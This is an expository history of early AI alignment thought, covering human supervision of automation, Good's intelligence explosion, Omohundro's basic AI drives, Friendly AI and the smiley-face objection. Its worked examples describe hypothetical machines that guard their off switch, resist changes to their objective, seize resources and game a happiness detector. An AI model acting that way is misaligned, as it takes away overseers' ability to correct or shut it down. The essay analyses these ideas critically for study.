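This work easily meets the conditions for early alignment research, because it consists of theorems, programs and experiments with people, and concerns where a machine's objective comes from. Hardly any of the researchers presented it as a way to control dangerous machines. Keeney and Raiffa wanted to help people make decisions. Abbeel and Ng regarded hand-written rewards as "a significant barrier" to wider use of learning programs, and Cobot's makers hoped to amuse the residents of LambdaMOO.

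Knox and Stone did not want a driving program to learn by crashing into barriers, and they left out the game's own score so that the trainer would have full control over what the program learned. Their concern was the harm that mistakes could cause while training a program that always did what earned approval.

A program trained on human approval could become a problem if it found other ways to earn that approval, such as hiding its mistakes or pressuring the trainer. This was not a concern with TAMER, which could only place blocks or push a car, or with Cobot, which had only nine actions. Minsky had worried in 1984 about programs that understand people's intentions, but he had no such program to examine. Researchers connected the two concerns mainly after 2010, when Russell brought inverse reinforcement learning into alignment research.

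## Human supervision of fast and opaque machines

The people who trained TAMER could correct it because they saw each block land and had time to press a key. People cannot correct a machine this way if it acts faster than they can follow. Wiener based a second argument on this problem in 1960, alongside his argument about stating purposes correctly. Engineers who studied pilots and plant operators later collected relevant evidence.

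### Supervision as feedback

Wiener pointed out that a person who supervises a machine is part of a feedback loop. Supervision can therefore fail, like any feedback, when information arrives too late. By the time a driver sees the danger and correctly brakes, the car may already have hit the wall.

A delay can make the gun that corrects half of its error each second swing further and further off target. Suppose that it starts 20 degrees off and each second corrects half of the error it had three seconds earlier. It reaches the target after two seconds but swings past because it is still responding to the old error of 20 degrees. The error is −25 degrees after five seconds and 30 degrees after twelve, and the swings keep growing even though the motor is as strong as before. Correcting only a tenth of the error each second would bring the gun safely onto the target, but much more slowly.

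Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. In his variation, the boy has to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom, and might drown before he finds it. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act before the damage becomes permanent, and a stop button shortens only the last step.

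This argument applies even to machines that people can eventually understand and that are no more intelligent than people. Wiener allowed that people may sooner or later be able to understand any machine they build, but the explanation could come perhaps years or generations after the machine has finished its task. His evidence was thin, since it came mainly from Samuel's checkers program, which posed no danger that required human intervention.

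He thought the same problem arises when the process is slower than the person. Science develops so slowly that 50 years are like a day in a person's life, so scientists see only a small part of what their work leads to. A supervisor can therefore fail because the consequences take too long to appear, and a faster stop button would not fix this either.

### Intelligent slaves

Wiener then compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His only support for this claim was a guess that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

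A slave has wants of his own, such as freedom and rest, and intelligence helps him satisfy them in ways that harm his owner. This reason for disobedience does not apply to a machine that has no wants of its own. A chess program can beat every human player and still stop when somebody closes the window. If Wiener meant that intelligence by itself produces disobedience, the chess program is a counterexample.

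His example better supports a different claim, that people can control very little even when their servants obey them completely. A Roman who knew little about his own business had to rely on what his Greek secretary told him, so the secretary effectively made the decisions, even if he was perfectly loyal. The same can happen with a machine. Suppose a program draws up the hospital robot's schedule each night from 40 measurements, and the head nurse has to approve it. She can reject any schedule, but if she can't tell a good one from a bad one, she will probably approve them all.

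Intelligence and obedience can also conflict when an order does not fit the situation. If someone tells the robot to wait outside a ward and a fire starts there, staying put is obedient but not very intelligent, while moving requires the robot to judge what the order was for. People can reduce this conflict by having the machine ask, as long as there is time for an answer. Wiener's claim is therefore too strong as a general law, but it holds for machines that people rely on in matters they cannot judge, or that have to act before anyone can reply.

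### Turning off the power

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing said that if machines came to think better than people, people might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not develop or recommend the idea, and mentioned it only to say that people would feel greatly humbled even if it worked. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, but thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

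Another part of the talk makes the switch look less reliable. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer in the 1840s, had said that it could do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a computer does what people order, but said they need not know what their orders will lead to. He thought people should be pleased when a machine surprises them, as a teacher is pleased when a pupil does.

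Someone who often cannot predict a machine will find it hard to recognise a strategic moment to switch it off. Surprise is welcome in a program that answers questions, because a person can ignore the answer. But when a machine that runs a power station does something unexpected, the operator has to know whether it is a clever improvement or the start of an accident before switching the machine off. Turing did not discuss this, but nine years later Wiener warned that people may not know "until too late" when to turn a machine off. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good, whom *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, wrote that a switch is not enough for a machine far more intelligent than people, and that people also have to watch its "motivation".

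### McCarthy's note and Weizenbaum's book

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, suggested a more practical rule in a computer file dated 26 September 1976. The file contains a draft of his comments on a paper by Marvin Minsky, followed by a letter to Minsky. The paper, written for a project that McCarthy calls the Future Study, covered the history of AI, the representation of knowledge, and what science fiction writers had imagined.

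McCarthy thought Minsky took the writers too seriously. He argued that a story needs a conflict between roughly equal opponents, decided by one person's effort, and that real problems with AI need not have that form. For cases like HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he wrote that people have to distinguish a program that gives advice from one with operational powers, which can act by itself. They should not give operational powers to a program they understand poorly if its actions could cause a disaster. They should also distinguish between using an advice program as a source of ideas and following it trustingly.

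The rule is useful because people can apply it without knowing what is wrong with a program. Poor understanding of the program is enough reason to deny it control. But McCarthy did not say how much understanding is enough, and his second distinction shows how the rule can fail. A doctor who always follows a program's advice has given it operational powers in practice, regardless of hospital policy.

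McCarthy also thought it possible to build obedient machines that fully inform the user of the consequences of every course of action they are considering. A program that plans five steps ahead, with ten options at each step, considers 100,000 courses of action. A user who spent one minute reading about each would need more than 200 working days. In the same note, McCarthy estimated that a program does nothing in a second that its designer could not do in a year. Given this difference in speed, the machine would have to summarise the consequences, and the user would have to trust the summary.

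The note counts Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, among AI's hostile critics. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* appeared the same year. In one chapter, *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, Weizenbaum (1976) describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe whose inhabitants always obey, and writes that no emperor has ever had such absolute authority.

He nevertheless thought that large AI programs are incomprehensible. According to *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, he argued that this was a main reason why computers should not handle many decisions, for example in law, psychotherapy and battlefield planning. The two views are compatible, because every instruction in a program may do exactly what its author wrote while nobody can predict what a million of them will do together.

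McCarthy and Weizenbaum agreed that people should not hand dangerous decisions to programs they do not understand. McCarthy's objection no longer applies once people understand the program well enough. But Weizenbaum also objected to giving computers tasks that require wisdom. A clear explanation of how a program judges a court case would not answer that objection, and neither would better supervision, because the objection is about which goals and decisions belong to people.

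In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a report that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) argued that incomprehensible systems and the need to trust them are strongly related. People who cannot check a system have to trust it if they want to use it. One contemporary reviewer of Weizenbaum's book put more weight on those in charge, arguing that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. The reviewer also said that designers could help by building programs that display their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, but both suggestions assume that the manager has time to question the program.

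### Ten levels of automation

Human-factors engineers treated supervision as a question of how to divide work between people and machines. In 1951 Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better. It describes people as better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly and applying force precisely. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reproduces the list and calls it obviously out of date.

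Operating machines remotely made it obvious that people and computers had to share control. A signal takes nearly three seconds to travel to the moon and back, so an operator on Earth steering a robot arm there acts on old information. The arm becomes unstable unless the operator makes a small movement and waits to see the result before making the next. In 1967 Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell proposed *supervisory control*, in which the operator would give a computer on the moon one part of a task at a time and the computer would make the quick corrections.

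Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea to remotely operated vehicles that search for and handle objects underwater, and introduced a scale with ten levels of automation. The table uses the later wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The example is a hospital robot whose route is blocked while it is carrying an urgent drug.

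| Level | What the computer does | With the blocked robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The nurse works out a new route |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists nine possible routes |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | It lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests the service corridor |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It takes the corridor after the nurse presses "yes" |
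| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It takes the corridor after 30 seconds unless she presses "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It takes the corridor and sends her a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It takes the corridor and answers if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | It sends a message only if it rates the change as important |
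| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It takes the corridor and accepts no instructions |

If the nurse does not answer a proposal, the robot waits at level 5 and acts at level 6. Suppose it proposes 1,000 changes of route in a month, 10 of them bad, and she has time to consider 400. If she answers only those, about 6 bad proposals will be among the 600 she ignores. At level 5 the robot carries out none of the 600, which prevents the bad changes but also holds up about 594 good ones, so some drugs arrive late. At level 6 it carries out all 600. If the nurse deals with the delays at level 5 by pressing "yes" without looking, the result is the same as at level 6. The scale shows who has the authority to decide but does not guarantee that the person uses it.

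In the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was building a supervisory control system at MIT in which an operator could program a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If it met more than a set force, the nut was still on, so the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. But by then the stick and the arm were usually in different positions, so even with a slow machine and a simple task, the program needed a special state to bring them back into line before the operator could steer.

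Sheridan and Verplank based their work on a review of undersea tasks and models of how operators and computers perform together. Their scale classifies levels of automation, so it does not show which level is safest. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never meant the scale to guide design. Critics later objected that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them, and can make new demands on them.

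### Why monitoring gets worse as machines improve

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described these new demands in a five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It dealt mainly with operators in chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable tries to remove them, but leaves them the tasks that nobody could automate. They then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly.

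The first is attention. Experiments on vigilance, which she credits to Mackworth (1950), showed that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not fix this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

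Operators also lose skill when they stop running a plant by hand. Studies found that experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new setting, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. Operators who have only watched for years may have become beginners again. They also forget how the plant works, since people remember best what they often use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have this experience.

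An operator who takes over also needs to know the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a computer doesn't have that time. Alarms may add to the confusion. In one large nuclear plant of the period, a loss of coolant would set off about 500 alarms in the first minute and 800 in the second.

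Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a leaking tank at 2 metres by opening the inlet valve. The valve starts 40 per cent open, and as the leak grows, the controller opens the valve another 10 percentage points each hour. The level stays at 2 metres for six hours, but then the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. Someone working the valve by hand would probably have noticed the trend much earlier.

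The last reason is the closest to Wiener's. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than people and takes more into account, then ask a person to check that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can check them while the process is running. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If people turned to the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail.

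Most of these problems grow as machines become more reliable. Suppose an operator works 200 shifts a year with a machine that fails once every 20 shifts. The operator takes over 10 times a year and handles 5 per cent of the failures badly, which leaves one bad outcome every two years. A better machine fails once every 2,000 shifts, so the operator takes over once in ten years and, for lack of practice, handles 60 per cent of failures badly. Bad outcomes are now about eight times rarer, at one every 17 years, but a designer who assumed that the operator would stay as good as before would have expected one every 200 years. The better machine is still worth having, but the designer was wrong to count on a degree of human protection that the improvement has largely removed.

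Bainbridge based the paper on other people's studies and her knowledge of industry, not on an experiment of her own. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The laboratory evidence on attention was strong, but the studies of computer help were more mixed. In one, performance got worse with the computer's help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex simulated cockpit. Pilots reported that they planned less deeply with an autopilot when outside conditions were abnormal but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, so automation can also free a supervisor to think.

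### Conditions for good supervision

Bainbridge recommended different arrangements depending on how fast a failure can develop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the operator has several minutes, manual shutdown can work. A failure that takes only seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

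Operators could keep their skills by controlling the process manually for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator. A simulator cannot teach faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to include general ways of solving problems. Bainbridge considered it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, later applied her idea of irony to their own field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

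Her advice to designers was more demanding. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously. These recommendations make McCarthy's demand for understanding more concrete, but a company that buys a computer for its speed may have to give up some of that speed to follow them.

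These studies meet the first condition for early alignment research because they include experiments and working systems. They only partly meet the second, because they concern how people keep control but deal mostly with equipment that breaks down. A stuck valve usually moves some reading off target eventually, but every reading may be on target when the objective itself is wrong. Wiener's bottle factory would have shown full production and no alarms until the owner ran out of money. To notice the problem, even an alert, well-trained operator would have needed to look at something the machine was not built to control, such as the stock of unsold bottles.

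## Self-improving machines and the aims to give them

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, thought about machines designed by other machines, unlike those in Bainbridge's plants, which people had designed and could redesign. People might then choose the aims of only the first machine. Over more than twenty years, Good suggested several quite different ways to keep such machines useful.

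### Good's proposals from 1959 to 1982

Good's earliest proposal is one sentence near the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture to IBM researchers mostly about artificial neural networks. He supposes that somebody spends perhaps $100 million on a machine good enough to design a better one. He expects an "explosion", after which machines will handle all the problems of science and technology. He thinks this may lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, so the important thing will be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

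He does not explain how to do this. Earlier in the lecture, he says that an organisation with an aim learns when it uses experience to change its procedure in ways that tend to improve it. An organisation can also get better at making such changes, which he calls learning of type II. The aim stays fixed at both levels, so a machine that learns in this sense can become very good at pursuing a bad aim without correcting it.

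Good thought that an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a critical size, so the period between having no very good machines and having a great many would be short. He considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen that period and give people a chance to adapt.

By 1962 Good was also asking who should control the machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that properly "motivated" machines could give useful political and economic advice. People would need this advice because the machines would cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation. Good answered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives by saying that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives. Rosenblueth and Wiener had argued much the same about the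 car that follows a man.

Good wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. This assumes their aims are compatible. If one machine's aim is to advance American interests and the other's is to advance Russian interests, the combined machine needs a new aim, and Good does not say where it would come from. Giving the United Nations control would still leave open what the machine should be told to do when member states disagree.

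*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is much better known. It uses the term "intelligence explosion" and describes the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An extract from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, published on Gizmodo, points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, which states that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

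The condition is partly circular, because a machine that gives honest advice about its own control is already under a good deal of control. It could still be useful if machines were docile while weak and people used their advice to control stronger ones, but people would then need a way to recognise a docile machine. Good expected to educate the machine like a child, partly by positive and negative reinforcement. Reinforcement can teach something the teacher did not intend, as it did with the bicycle program that rode in circles.

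Good also tried to put a price on the machine. An economist had estimated John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine could also make humanity redundant. The uncertain sign matters more than the size of the estimate. If success is sure to be worth a megakeynes, spending a thousandth of a keynes on the attempt pays off whenever the chance of success is above one in a billion. But if success is as likely to do a megakeynes of harm as of good, its expected value is zero and the attempt is not worth any money.

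*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers. By then Good no longer trusted an off switch as a safeguard. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but nobody formed the association. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints his argument that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon made the work urgent, because the effects would be enormous, whether good or bad.

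In another passage of the 1970 article, Good imagines that machines replace people and carry on a complex society without being conscious. He gives this "zombie" world a utility of zero, and puts the many societies in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury below zero. A machine that maximised Good's utility function might therefore replace a miserable society with an unconscious one. Most people who want machines to serve human beings would consider that a catastrophe, so Good had not stated his proposed aim in a form that was safe to carry out.

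By 1982 Good doubted that people would settle the matter themselves. He observed that philosophical problems were nowhere near solution after 2,500 years, and wrote that building an ultraintelligent machine and then asking it to solve them "cannot be ruled out". This reverses the order he had recommended in 1959. The machine would need some aim while it worked, and people would need a reason to believe its answer. The plan is most plausible for a machine that only answers questions, but Good had described in 1970 how a machine could use its advice to gain power over its operators.

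Good's opinion became gloomier with age. According to Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" in the opening sentence of the 1965 paper should probably be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

### The intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's argument for the explosion takes up only a few lines of the 1965 paper. Written out in full, with the steps he left unstated, it goes as follows:

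1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. Such a machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Somebody asks it to do so, or it improves itself.
5. Each machine improves on the last by enough, and fast enough, for the process to continue.
6. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind.

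Most of Good's evidence was for premise 1. The human cortex has about five billion neurons, and he expected electronic parts to work about a million times faster than a neuron. He thought a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of a whole brain, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if people built one within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive before the end of the century.

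Premise 2 is hard to dispute, and step 3 follows from it and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. On premise 4, Good discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually. This solves the problem of the machine's self-interest, but Good did not ask whether the machine's aims would survive all the changes.

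The argument depends most on premise 5, which Good supported least. The British computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He had made a similar argument about animals in 1962, saying that the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more again. He gave no data for any of these ratios.

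Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. A note to the 1962 article suggests that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise and so "mentally unbalanced", as a company can grow too large. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer, such as that a larger head would make them top-heavy. He thought it "odds on", or more likely than not, that machines have no ceiling. The book's editor added that some problems might still take even a very intelligent machine a long time.

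A process can also slow down without reaching a fixed ceiling. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes a machine better at finding more improvements, but the easiest ones come first. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale and designs one that is 50 per cent better. The table compares a process in which every later machine also makes a 50 per cent improvement with one in which the percentage halves each time.

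| Generation | Ability if the gain stays at 50 per cent | Ability if the gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 225 | 188 |
| 4 | 338 | 211 |
| 5 | 506 | 224 |

The numbers in the middle column grow without limit, while those on the right never pass about 238. Both processes satisfy premises 1 to 4 and begin with the same improvement, so those premises don't determine which will happen. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that progress would be fast, partly because there might already be plenty of computers to run many copies of the first capable program. Having those computers available would be a reason to expect a large jump, but not an endless series of jumps.

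A machine could escape human control even if there were a limit to how much it could improve. If people have an ability of 100, an ability of 238 might be enough. The danger depends more on how far ahead machines get, how quickly they get there, and what they are trying to achieve.

### Paperclips

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of a very capable machine with a trivial aim. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

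Wiener's bottle factory stops when its owner runs out of money, because the machine controls only production. Bostrom's paperclip machine can acquire whatever it needs, so nothing outside it stops production. Bostrom also rejected the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that its goal was silly. The machine may understand that people find paperclips unimportant, but this gives it no reason to make fewer. He recommended giving a superintelligence friendliness or philanthropy as its top goal from the start.

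Limiting the number of paperclips may not solve the problem. Burden describes a version in which the machine has to make a million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to build more equipment and count again. Bostrom added many such refinements in his later book *Superintelligence*.

The paperclip example shows that an extremely capable machine could still produce a bad outcome. It does little to show how likely that is, since nobody would deliberately make paperclips a machine's highest goal. To show that the danger is more general, someone had to argue that machines with many different goals would behave similarly.

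### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument at a conference in Memphis on 3 March 2008, as he recalls in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His example was a robot that plays chess. The abstract on Omohundro's page *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) states that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". Whatever the machine's goal, it will tend to

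- improve itself;
- make its choices consistent, as if it had a utility function;
- keep its utility function unchanged;
- protect itself;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Nobody has to program these tendencies. They are instrumental goals, which the machine pursues because they help it to reach others.

The tendency to be consistent arises because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose the hospital robot prefers charger B to charger A, C to B, and A to C, and that each move uses 1 per cent of its battery. After three moves it is back where it started with 3 per cent less charge, and it still prefers to move. A robot that can rewrite its own program and aims to conserve its battery has a reason to remove this loop.

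Self-protection follows from an expected-utility calculation. Suppose a chess robot gets 1 point for each game it plays and can play 10 games a day for 1,000 days. There is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will unplug it before it begins, but it can reduce that risk to 1 per cent by spending the first day guarding its plug.

| Choice | Games if it stays on | Chance it stays on | Expected points |
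|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plug alone | 10,000 | 0.80 | 8,000 |
| Guard the plug | 9,990 | 0.99 | 9,890 |

A chess-playing robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, even if it has no fear of death and gets no reward for staying on, because it cannot play chess while it is unplugged.

A designer might try to remove this motive by giving the robot points for being unplugged. In this example, the robot leaves the plug alone only if the bonus is above about 9,948 points. Above 10,000, it gains more by getting somebody to unplug it than by playing chess. A bonus of 9,970 would work at first, but after 500 days only 5,000 games are left, and the same bonus then gives the robot a strong reason to get itself unplugged. Burden reports that Nate Soares and colleagues later studied this problem in more general terms and found a drawback to every way of assigning a value to shutdown.

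A similar calculation explains why the robot would protect its objective. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, 2013) considers a proposal to change a chess robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers. Suppose the changed robot would play 5,000 games of each. Its new function would score this at 10,000, but the robot decides using its old one, which counts only the 5,000 games of chess, so it resists the change. In a human example from Yudkowsky and colleagues, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges the result by the values he has now.

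Omohundro allowed that a machine might sometimes change its own utility function. For example, one with very little memory might simplify the function to free space. He considered such cases rare, and expected most machines to store their utility function in several places and defend it against intruders and manipulation.

The drive to acquire resources is the simplest to explain. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states each drive as a conditional: if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, then it should try to get more. It should seek copies of itself and better algorithms for the same reason. Omohundro added that hundreds of posts had attacked this reasoning.

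### Machines that do not maximise

Omohundro's conditional statements are hard to deny, so most disagreement is about which real machines meet the conditions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves it searches. More computing power would let it search more moves, but stealing a computer would never be among them.

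This is correct for an ordinary chess program but does not cover a robot that plans its movements in a room, because the plug is then part of the world the robot searches. The objection therefore limits the argument to machines that can represent their own operation and act on it. Omohundro accepted something close to this, since he wrote about advanced systems that model themselves.

A machine may also act in the wider world without maximising anything. The hospital robot can follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand, and Simon's creature takes the first acceptable option. Burden notes that people do not obviously maximise expected utility either, so maximising is not necessary for human-level intelligence. It is unclear whether the same is true of machines much more intelligent than people.

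Omohundro answers that inconsistent machines waste resources and so have a reason to become consistent. But consistency alone does not produce the drives. An observer can describe the rule-following robot as maximising a function that gives it 1 point whenever it obeys the rule for its present situation. If no rule mentions the plug, guarding it gains the robot no points, so the robot can be perfectly consistent and still let people switch it off. Kreindler and Jameson had found much the same for linear controllers. For the drives to follow, the utility function must also concern what happens in the world over a long period, such as the number of chess games played.

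*AI prediction case study 5* separates a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weak claim in Omohundro's paper. This is fair, because one plausible machine with these drives is enough to show that they are possible. The strong claim requires knowledge of how people will build and train their machines, which no argument about ideal agents can provide.

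A machine with a drive will also not necessarily fight people over it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered machines that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Suppose that winning a conflict is worth 100 to the machine, losing is worth 0 and cooperating is worth 60. Conflict is then the better choice only if the chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If people can make cooperation worth 90, the chance has to exceed 90 per cent. If the machine is certain to win, cooperation has to be worth 100 to match conflict. Shulman's argument is therefore most reassuring about the machines that people would meet first, and it gives people a reason to treat them well.

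### Friendly AI

If a machine tends to keep whatever objective it begins with, people have to get the objective right before the machine is powerful enough to defend it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) made this its central idea seven years before Omohundro's paper. It defines Friendly AI as AI that makes plans in the real world and benefits people without harming them.

Yudkowsky ruled out any design that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected such a design to fail in the long run. He also assumed that people could not restrain the machine by force. These conditions exclude most of the methods engineers use for supervision, but a design that met them would be safe even if every switch and lock failed.

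Part of the difficulty is that people mix their goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Yudkowsky imagines a planet whose people disagree about which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want the right and the Sinisters want the left, but both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller should find out which side is safer and direct cars there. If the programmers had told it to use the right, it would have repeated any mistake they had made about which side was safer.

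The machine should therefore treat its stated objective as a possibly mistaken description of what people want. Yudkowsky called this *external reference semantics*. Suppose the hospital robot puts the probability that its staff care most about speed at night at 70 per cent, and that they care most about quiet at 30 per cent. A nurse then complains about the noise, which is four times as likely if quiet matters most. The probability that quiet matters most rises to 0.3 × 4 ÷ (0.3 × 4 + 0.7), or 63 per cent, and the robot slows down. The complaint is information about the goal, so the robot has no reason to resist it.

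This improves on a fixed objective, but it works only while the machine is uncertain. If the robot is already 99.9 per cent sure that speed matters most, the same complaint raises the probability that quiet matters most from 0.1 to just 0.4 per cent, and it continues as before. Somebody also has to specify how complaints relate to what people want, and a mistake there would affect everything the robot learns.

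Another problem is keeping the aim intact while the machine rewrites itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that it might have to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophic one. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the aim, the aim would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Ordinary testing cannot establish such a low error rate, so they hoped for something closer to proof. An engineer may be able to prove that a chess computer searches for winning positions rather than losing ones, even though nobody can prove by inspection that it will beat the world champion. They thought people might similarly be able to guarantee a machine's aim even if they cannot guarantee the result.

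Yudkowsky later abandoned most of the 2001 design. Burden reports that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. By 2004 he ranked the problems differently. He thought that keeping an aim stable under self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory and that choosing a good aim was harder. The hardest problem, in his view, was finding a framework in which the machine's aim would be what its programmers thought it was.

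### Hibbard's proposal to reward happiness

In a 2001 essay on superintelligent machines for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a more concrete aim, human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. The more intelligent machines would receive a positive reward when people are happy and a negative one when people are unhappy. Hibbard preferred this to laws like Asimov's because a reward can guide a machine in situations that no law covers.

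Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could satisfy the detector without making anyone happy. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He applied the example to Hibbard by name in a 2008 book chapter.

For example, suppose that the detector scores a real smile at 0.9 and a small drawing of one at 0.95, because nobody trained it on drawings. Cheering up a patient uses 100 units of energy and printing a face uses 0.001. With 1,000 units, the machine can cheer up ten patients for a total of 9 points, or print a million faces for 950,000. Even if the detector was right about every photograph its designers tested, searching for the highest score leads the machine to errors like this one.

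Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had assumed a very poor version of the idea. He argued that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a detector that recognises human expressions more accurately than people do, and that tiny pictures will certainly not fool it.

This answers the smiley-face example but not the general objection. A detector might be wrong about only one in a million of the things a machine could show it. If the machine can try a billion things, it will still find about a thousand errors, and it needs only one that is easy to repeat. In Hibbard's original plan, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness, and engineers would then build what they had learned permanently into more capable machines. The detector would therefore have to withstand a machine far more intelligent than the one that learned it. Yudkowsky answered in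 a 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*, that more accuracy on the training examples does not help if the examples fit several different ideas of happiness.

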